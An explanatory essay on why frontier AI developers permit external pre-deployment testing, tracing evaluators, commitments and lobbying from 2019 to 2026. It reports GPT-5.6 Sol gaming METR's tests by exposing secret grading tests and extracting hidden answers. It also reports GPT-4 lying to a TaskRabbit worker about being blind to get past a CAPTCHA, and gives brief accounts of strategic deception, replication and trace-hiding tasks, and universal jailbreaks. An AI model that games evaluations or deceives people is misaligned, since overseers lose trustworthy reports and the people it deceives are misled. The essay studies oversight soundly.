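# Why frontier AI developers commission external pre-deployment testing

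## What is external pre-deployment testing, and how can we tell why developers agree to it?

External pre-deployment testing is the examination of an AI model, before its public release, by people who do not work for the company that built it. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at the time, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes participation as voluntary, with only a few developers taking part.

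The tests have different aims. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could cause or contribute to serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or helping someone grow a pathogen. Red teaming tries to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to prevent misuse. Other tests examine how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users or deliberately performs badly when it detects signs that it is being tested.

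Sometimes outsiders review the developer's experiments instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained copies of it to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. Few outside groups have the computing power to repeat this work, so OpenAI showed outsiders its methods and results, asked for criticism, and changed the final procedure in response, according to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

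An evaluator is the outside organisation or government institute that does the testing, and there are few of them. The private evaluators Brundage and colleagues list are METR, a US nonprofit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that nobody gave the model; SecureBio, which covers biological risk; and Irregular, which covers cyberattacks. The main government evaluators are the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Developers also recruit individual experts. For GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of specialists try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, then score how much it would help a novice compared with someone like themselves.

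Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and evaluators usually receive one of the last. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch. *A Science of Scheming* lists Apollo's tests of an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4 in 2026. A finding about an early snapshot may describe behaviour that the developer has since trained away, while testing a near-final checkpoint leaves the developer little time to act on the results. The public usually learns the results from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, and sometimes from a separate report by the evaluator.

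External tests also differ in whether the developer pays for them and whether they need its permission. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline the money. METR is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though it does accept free use of their models, so the developers it works with permit its testing but don't buy it. Other tests need no permission. METR's list of its evaluations includes three from 2025 marked as having no company involvement, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator working this way has to wait until the model is released, sees only what the public sees, and cannot affect the release. Strictly speaking, developers "commission" only the tests they pay for, but the question of why they agree applies to both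 paid and unpaid testing that they permit, since they could have refused either.

### One case: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (presumably one with its refusals removed). METR used both through an online interface and never held the model itself. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before answering. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its coding software and new answers to a questionnaire about risk.

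METR then ran its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, a set of software tasks rated by how long they take a skilled human. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate its "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR produced three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon but considered none of them robust, because the model cheated. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the secret tests used for grading, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range that the tasks can measure. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence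 interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

METR still concluded in its safety assessment that the model was not far more capable than its contemporaries and would not enable fully automated AI research. Because the independent test had failed, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text before publication. METR reports an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information, and that nobody should mistake the exercise for "robust formal oversight".

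The report came out on 26 June, the same day OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners. The US government had requested this limited start, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which summarised METR's findings and suggested that the cheating might stem from better instruction following and from training the model to persist. SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo and UK AISI also examined the model, and four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June.

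### Why consent needs explaining

External testing takes up a developer's staff time. Engineers set up special access, other staff answer questionnaires, and lawyers read drafts. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, acknowledges that repeating a company's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power. Confidential information could also leak. METR's account of how it protects such information (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with knowledge of unreleased models limited to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename. These are heavy precautions for a small nonprofit, and a developer has to trust that they work.

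Delay may be the biggest drawback of external testing for developers. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to sign off early to meet a launch date, and an outside team is one more group to wait for. A rival that skips external testing avoids this added delay.

External testing can also produce bad news for developers. Apollo Research reported that the snapshot of Claude Opus 4 it tested engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. It also reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognising a test as a test) it had seen. A month after METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the trade press was still covering it in stories such as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

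Brundage and colleagues, who argue for more auditing, list reasons why developers should want it: finding faults before they become expensive incidents, earning the trust of business customers and government agencies, having evidence to show a court, and gaining an advantage in bidding for contracts. Their list doesn't show whether any developer acted on those reasons. The possible motives to check are the wish to avoid or prepare for regulation, good relations with governments, access to expertise the company lacks, protection in court, reputation, and pressure from employees and researchers.

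People within a company may also have different motives for external testing. The safety researcher who invites an evaluator may want to learn what the tests find, while the lawyer who approves the contract may want a record that testing took place, and the policy team may want evidence to show a minister. A benefit can be counted as a motive if, without it, the company would test less, later, or with different evaluators. A company can have several motives at once, and because we can't observe them directly, we have to rely on four kinds of indirect evidence.

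### Four kinds of evidence

OpenAI says that outside assessments validate its safety claims, guard against blind spots, and build trust by making its process more transparent. The Frontier Model Forum says they can confirm a developer's own results, check those results by different methods, and supply skills or capacity that the developer lacks. These statements deserve some weight, and OpenAI's mention of trust is a fairly open admission that reputation matters. But they come from public documents written for customers and officials. A company that tested mainly to soften proposed legislation or prepare for a lawsuit would have every reason to leave that out, so the absence of such motives from these documents is almost no evidence against them.

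Timing is harder for developers to misrepresent. If a developer starts testing just after a threat or an opportunity appears, the two may be connected. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These agreements look like a response to the government, but they could equally be a response to the technology. The Next Web, writing about the same agreements, pointed to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with immediate consequences for national security, as the kind of model the programme exists to catch. Or the three newcomers may not have wanted to be left out. Because events in this industry often happen close together, a date alone is seldom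 enough to tell which of them caused a developer to agree to testing.

The format of the testing may prove better evidence of a developer's motives than its start date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising, for risks from misaligned AI, than assessment of a single model at launch. We would therefore expect a developer that wanted only information about those risks to move towards periodic assessment, and one that wanted reassurance to publish on launch day to keep having each model tested at launch.

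A third approach compares developers that commission external tests with those that do not. If all the companies selling to governments did so and the rest did not, that would suggest that government sales are a motive. But there are few companies to compare, and the ones that test a lot also tend to be American and rich, with large safety teams and access to officials, so it is hard to isolate any one motive. It is also unclear which developers belong in which group. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors. A count of named evaluators would therefore understate how much external testing it does. A developer missing from an evaluator's list may have refused testing or may never have been asked.

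In principle, the most informative evidence is how a developer responds when testing works against its interests, since any developer can welcome favourable results. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let METR publish a failed measurement, which led to some awkward headlines, but METR had not called the model dangerous. UK AISI's findings on the safeguards were less comfortable for OpenAI. In every round of testing, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many forbidden requests, for cyberattack tasks. It often needed only hours to develop one, and it expected further testing to find more like them. OpenAI patched the specific attacks, published the finding in its own system card, and released the model. It was willing to publish bad news but not to delay the launch over it, which is about equally consistent with wanting expert help and wanting a reputation for candour.

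The cases where testing would hurt a developer most are also the most likely to stay hidden. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It disclosed that any participant could have left silently, for any reason, before approving the release of its information, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also says that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good working relationships shaped such judgements. The gap could be wider with government testing because, as The Next Web observes, a company that found something alarming in its own model could legally decline to submit it. The record therefore overrepresents developers that tolerated scrutiny, and the occasions when they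 did.

### What each motive predicts

No single observation can show why a developer agreed to testing, but different motives lead to different behavior, most clearly in what the developer makes public. A developer that only wants expertise can use a private report to fix the fault, while one that wants a better reputation gains nothing until other people hear of the test. A developer that wants better government relations or legal protection falls in between, since it needs to reach only a few officials or a future judge.

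| Candidate motive | Timing | Choice of evaluator | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding or preparing for regulation | Grows while rules are pending; fades if the threat passes (avoiding) or settles into the form the rules require (preparing) | Bodies that lawmakers recognise | Visible promises and summaries; detail optional |
| Government relationships | Follows changes of government, policy or contracts | Government institutes | Little needed; results go to officials |
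| Missing expertise | Early enough to fix faults; more when a model nears a dangerous capability | Specialists in biology, cyberattack or classified subjects | Indifferent; a private report is enough |
| Protection in court | Before every major release, with dated records | Established names with accepted methods | Careful files; reluctance to record faults left unfixed |
| Reputation | Around launches, after scandals, or when a rival does it | Well-known and visibly independent | Prominent when favourable, muted when not |
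| Pressure from staff and researchers | After resignations, open letters or internal disputes | Groups that safety researchers respect | Full methods, bad news included |

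## How did outside testing begin, from 2019 to 2023?

In 2019, OpenAI gave outsiders early access to GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It announced the model in February but at first released only the smallest of four versions. The middle two followed in May and August, and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The nine months gave OpenAI time to study those risks and everyone else time to get used to convincing machine-written text.

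Meanwhile, four research groups studied GPT-2. Cornell University studied how easily people fall for disinformation written by a language model, and a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone had retrained the model on specialised material.

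The main reason OpenAI gave was that it lacked expertise. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the company could not devote significant resources to fighting the most skilled attackers, such as state-backed groups, and that it supported outside researchers who worked on defences. They also wrote that what OpenAI had learned from its partners was one reason it felt confident enough to release the two largest versions of GPT-2. But the decision mattered less by then, because students had already replicated the model and one group had published its copy.

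The partners were not very independent. Researchers from Cornell and Middlebury co-wrote OpenAI's report. The standard contract required a partner to update OpenAI every four weeks, submit any manuscript to it 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and get its written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, a narrower power than it later had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. However, either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, so a partner who embarrassed OpenAI could lose access to the model.

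*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who got early access to models, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access over unflattering results. OpenAI continued to choose its own testers.

In April 2022 OpenAI began previewing DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, to a limited number of trusted users. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) says the purpose was to learn about the technology's capabilities and limitations. Within about a month the early users had created more than 3 million images, and OpenAI had improved its text filters and was starting to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. OpenAI later listed DALL-E 2 among the models that outside experts had helped it red team. But the preview was also the start of a product launch, so it's hard to say how much of it was for safety.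 In a document quoted in an article held by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI acknowledged that the preview carried a risk, because even a harmless demonstration could lead others to invest more in similar technology.

### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI took a more organised approach with GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education, healthcare, economics, fairness, disinformation, and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). They tested both early versions of the model and later ones with safeguards still in development.

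For the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours testing GPT-4, and most received about $100 an hour. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found a place to make the compound.

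OpenAI brought in specialists months before launching GPT-4 and used their findings to change the model before release. For example, it collected more training data to make GPT-4 refuse requests for help synthesising dangerous chemicals. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted expertise it lacked.

The testing was still shallow. Lauren Kahn, who studies military uses of AI, spent about 10 hours on it and saw it as little more than an exploratory exercise, according to *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023). She valued it mainly for getting policymakers and technologists to talk to each other. Another tester, Aviv Ovadya, argued in *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (Marketplace, 2023) that red teaming mostly protects the system itself, and that public institutions and trust also needed defending from the damage GPT-4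 could do.

OpenAI's choice of experts also limited what they could find. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledged that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that OpenAI's way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Murgia found only one African tester, the Nairobi lawyer Boru Gollo. Roya Pakzad tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi.

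### What ARC Evals tested

OpenAI also asked ARC Evals (later METR), a small evaluation team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), to assess power-seeking, and in particular whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously. To do this, the model would have to keep itself running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained the choice in an interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023). She said that most technologies need a human to decide when to use them, which limits the damage, but a power-seeking system could keep going without one. She argued that someone should therefore check whether such systems are safe before they are built, and certainly before they have access to the internet.

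ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that repeatedly ran the model's commands on a computer and returned the results. The model could write out its reasoning before acting and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this system, given a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down.

ARC Evals broke the problem into smaller tasks, including running a phishing attack (tricking a specific person into giving up information), installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding the model's traces on the server it was using. The team simulated the results of actions that could cause real harm. For example, if the model tried to email a target, the message went to a researcher, who wrote the reply, as ARC Evals described on its website in 2023.

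In the best-known test, GPT-4 used TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. A worker on the site asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should make up an excuse and not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

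The model had more help than this story suggests. ARC had no good way to connect it to the web, so a person browsed for it, following its instructions. In some tests, staff also chose the best of several outputs or corrected mistakes, such as invented facts, to see whether the model would then succeed. Barnes called some of these methods hacks. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), so it tried to identify the weaknesses that fine-tuning might remove and fix them by hand.

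Even with this help, GPT-4 did badly. It could list the steps of a phishing campaign but did them in the wrong order, sending the link before building the website. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at autonomous replication.

This was only a preliminary conclusion. ARC had tested several early versions but not the final one, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that ARC would have to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk. It published the report along with the model, so it clearly had not waited for a reliable judgement. That may have been reasonable, since GPT-4 was failing at fairly basic steps, but it means that ARC's approval was not strictly a condition of release.

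### What Anthropic promised, and what it paid

ARC had also been working with Anthropic since November 2022 to test whether Claude could "survive and spread", the same question about replication. On 8 March 2023, the week before GPT-4 came out, Anthropic announced that it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent, external organisation evaluate both the capabilities and the safety of its models. The plan gave outsiders a larger role than OpenAI had given the GPT-2 partners.

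In June, Anthropic went further and asked the government to require external red teaming before release. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* responded to a request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, for comments on how to hold AI companies to account. Anthropic wanted good testers to be available before the requirement took effect, because most people with the necessary skills worked at AI companies. It also called for more public funding for evaluation research and for "robust but lightweight" assessments that would not undermine American competitiveness.

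This doesn't look like an attempt to avoid regulation, since Anthropic was asking for a rule. It could have been an attempt to prepare for one, because a company that already worked with ARC would have found such a rule easier to meet than a competitor starting from nothing. It is also what a company would write if it simply believed that outside testing was necessary. The comment alone can't settle which. (Anthropic also supported including red teaming in the voluntary commitments that the White House announced that July.)

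Anthropic told the NTIA that an ordinary customer's access was not enough to test a highly capable model, and that it was building an interface to let ARC fine-tune its models without handling the underlying files. ARC had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4. Few customers or officials would ever notice this engineering work, so it suggests that at least some people at Anthropic wanted the test to work.

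The tests took a lot of Anthropic's staff time. Anthropic had expected the work with ARC to be straightforward, but ARC needed "significant science and engineering support", and the staff who provided it full-time were unavailable for Anthropic's own evaluations, according to the company's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023).

Auditors usually tell a company little about their methods, to protect the integrity of the test. This was part of the problem, because the company's staff know best how to get its model to perform at its limits. After reading ARC's final report, Anthropic's staff realised that they could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Anthropic had already suggested that companies and auditors temporarily exchange staff, while admitting that this would create conflicts of interest.

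Anthropic might have learned more about what Claude could do by having those engineers run their own tests. Its willingness to spend their time on ARC instead suggests that it saw some value in having an outsider do the work, whether as a check on its own judgement or as something to show others.

### From advice to assurance

Outside testing also became more public in 2023. At DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas that August, about 2,200 people took part in a challenge to find flaws in AI models. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped organise the event, which had the White House's approval and included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Computing's *The social engineering of the self*. A large crowd can find biases and odd failures that a small team would miss, but a public challenge is a poor way to test for knowledge of nerve agents. Reputation and good relations with government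 are therefore more plausible motives here than for the months of private work on GPT-4.

OpenAI also set up a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts to replace one-off recruitment before each major release. It took applications until 1 December 2023 in fields from chemistry and child safety to linguistics. It paid members for work that might take as little as 5 to 10 hours a year and often required a non-disclosure agreement. The network made expert advice easier to get but did not make the experts more independent, and OpenAI decided whom to call on for each project. OpenAI later listed the other choices involved in planning an external red-teaming campaign, such as its scope, the model versions testers receive and the format of their reports.

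By 2023 ARC Evals was considering offering certification to companies, a different role from that of the GPT-2 partners, who had advised OpenAI on misuse and bias and were not expected to certify that the model was safe. ARC Evals argued that a developer alone should not decide whether to build or release an AI system that carried a significant risk of global catastrophe. Barnes wanted companies to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, because using a dangerous model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it. At the end of the year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) published the team's research on autonomous replication in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They argued that measuring this ability could help determine what security and monitoring a model needs.

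Anthropic was already calling ARC its "independent auditing partner". But ARC Evals said in 2023 that it had not yet completed what it considered an authoritative evaluation of any model. Barnes later wrote that METR had never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. No law required the companies to invite ARC Evals back, and outside testing declined after mid-2023.

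## Do developers promise testing to keep binding rules away?

In July 2023, at about the time that outside testing began to decline, seven AI companies promised the White House that every major new model would undergo it. One explanation for promises like this is that companies volunteer just enough to make legislation look unnecessary. This goes further than saying that companies dislike regulation, because it implies that they would test less if nobody were threatening to pass a law.

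Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) worked out this logic for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes effort because people have to inform themselves and organise. If they do campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a mandatory standard.

A simplified example shows why companies would do "just enough". Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. Campaigning is worthwhile only if the voluntary clean-up is worth less than 6, so companies that want to avoid the law offer 6. In general, the public won't campaign if B(law) − B(voluntary) ≤ c, where B is the benefit to the public and c is the cost of a campaign. If c is 12, nobody will campaign even if the companies offer nothing. If a disaster makes people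 angry and organised enough that c falls to 1, the companies have to offer 9, and some may prefer to fight the law or accept it. Voluntary effort should therefore rise and fall with the threat of legislation, at least until a law is so likely that trying to prevent it is pointless.

Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals in US states around 1990. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to cut releases more. They also showed that, under some conditions, pre-empting a law leaves both sides better off because both avoid the political fight. So even if AI developers test to avoid regulation, the public might still benefit.

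The good deal is less likely for AI testing than for pollution, because regulators could count tonnes of chemicals but outsiders can't easily see how well a developer tests its models. A promise of testing may therefore reassure lawmakers almost as much as the testing itself. Developers can also free-ride on each other's testing. If OpenAI's testing persuades Congress not to legislate, even developers that test nothing benefit. A joint promise partly solves this problem, and AI companies have made three prominent ones.

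### Three sets of promises

The first is the list in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which seven companies agreed to in July 2023. The second is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. The third is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general).

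| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | The same seven, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Outside testing | "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", using independent experts | Risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate"; external red-teaming listed as a best practice | "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check that the company's controls work |
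| Room for escape | Only models stronger than anything yet released; lapses when regulation arrives | Companies explain how outsiders are involved "if at all"; sensitive commercial details can stay private | No stated penalty; no named auditor; no apparent duty to publish |

In 2023 the companies promised red-teaming "for all major public releases of new models within scope". This covered only models that were more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that stayed slightly behind the leader could therefore have released model after model without having promised to test any of them. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which mostly closed this gap. It also added a qualification about privacy laws,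 regulations and contractual obligations. Neither version specified how long the testing should last or how much access the experts should have. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the companies had not settled who would audit the technology or hold them accountable.

The Seoul commitments were broader, since they covered risk assessment throughout a model's life and included companies from Europe, Asia and the Middle East. But they were weaker on outside testing, because a company could satisfy the last commitment by stating publicly that no outsiders take part in its assessments.

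The 2026 accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the outside auditor's task as assessing whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is an audit of the company's safety process, and the auditor could complete it without trying to make an unreleased model misbehave, so it isn't external pre-deployment testing of the kind promised in 2023. The audit could still be useful, because the controls include those meant to stop models from hacking other systems during training. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently pick their own evaluators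 and keep the findings private.

The 2023 document doesn't read like an attempt to replace legislation. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said new laws would be necessary. The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. ASIS International's *Major Tech Companies Commit to Voluntarily Regulate Development of AI* quotes OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, presenting them as a contribution to the laws that policymakers around the world were considering.

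However, the White House and the companies both wrote the document, and the White House had its own reasons to describe the promises as a step towards law. In September 2023 it still said it was moving "urgently on regulatory action" (*Fact Sheet*, 2023). The threat of regulation was real enough to give the companies a reason to try to pre-empt it, whatever they had signed.

### Did the companies keep the 2023 promises?

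If companies made the promises mainly to calm lawmakers, we would expect them to neglect whatever lawmakers could not easily check. The best evidence on this comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The study divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

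The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did best where the market already rewarded them, with all 16 reporting what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

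Eight of the 16 companies earned the point for external red-teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft did not, though they were among the original seven signatories. The original seven did much better overall than the eight that joined in September (69% against 45%), but only slightly better on external red-teaming, where four companies from each group earned the point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks on the White House's list, which included biological weapons and self-replication.

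These results are weaker evidence of broken promises than they look. A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public record, and the companies had not promised to publish everything. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not frontier developers and may have had few models in scope. However, the passes are generous in one respect, because the indicator doesn't distinguish a few days of contractor work from months of specialist work.

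The bigger problem is that nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using outside testers, so their high scores may show only that they promised what they were doing anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether it changed their behavior. Without such reports, the study can't show whether the promise caused the outside testing that half of the signatories documented.

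The decline in testing after mid-2023 also doesn't show whether developers promised testing to keep binding rules away. They may have tested less because the promise had already served that purpose. But few models clearly stronger than GPT-4 came out in the following months, so there was also less to test under the original scope.

### What developers asked lawmakers for

Lobbying is more direct evidence, because companies tell lawmakers which rules they want and sometimes what they would give in return. Perrigo (2023) obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, and reported on it in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that the EU should not automatically treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, and described at length the precautions it was already taking. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now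 told TIME that OpenAI boasted about its safety work but objected to proposals to make that work the legal minimum.

OpenAI publicly asked for regulation in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models and require independent audits of them. Two years later, with a different administration in power, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind about the drawbacks of regulation, or about China. But the change also fits the theory, which predicts that a company will offer more when a law seems likely.

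California's SB 1047 came closest to turning the 2023 promises into law in the United States. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final version would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan, assess whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

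OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener answered that the bill only asked large developers to test their models for catastrophic risk, as they had already committed to do. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta was particularly worried about its effect on developers who, like Meta, let anyone download their models.

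Anthropic instead began by asking for major changes to the bill, especially to prevent the state from punishing companies before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted many of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were.

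A company could oppose SB 1047 without opposing outside scrutiny. The bill also dealt with legal liability and required developers to be able to shut their models down, and a company could reasonably prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. Yet no comparable federal law was close to passing. The federal bill that OpenAI had endorsed that summer would have made the US AI Safety Institute permanent without making its tests compulsory. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, which would have forced them to hire independent auditors, but two years later they signed an accord in which they volunteered to have them. They seem to object less to being audited than to a state being able to penalise them over it.

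OpenAI explicitly linked testing to regulation in 2025. In its March proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan, it suggested that developers could volunteer to work with a redesigned federal AI institute, which would evaluate their models, and in return receive protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. In August, it similarly proposed to Newsom that California treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

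OpenAI already had a federal testing agreement, so this exchange would have required little more of it. The exchange would have turned a voluntary arrangement, which OpenAI could presumably have left, into protection from binding rules. This is the best direct evidence for the pre-emption theory, but it can't explain why the testing began. OpenAI had signed its agreement in August 2024, seven months before it proposed the exchange, and had been giving outsiders early access to its models since 2019. It also continued to let private groups such as METR and Apollo test its models, which the proposals would not have rewarded.

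### What happened when the federal threat receded

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report the results of certain red-team tests to the government. The new administration made clear that it wanted fewer rules. If developers had been testing mainly to hold off federal regulation, we would expect them to have started cutting back.

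Leading developers clearly didn't stop external testing after Trump took office, and there is little sign that others cut back. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI brought in biology specialists for GPT-5. In 2026 four companies took part in METR's review of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, and the number of developers with agreements to show CAISI their models grew from two to five. Some companies may still have cut back unnoticed, because nobody publishes a count of all external tests and Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three weeks before Trump took office.

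Some developers became more casual about their promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation several weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. The commitments did little to constrain developers. Google had used outside testers, but the wording left it largely free to decide when and how to tell the public about them.

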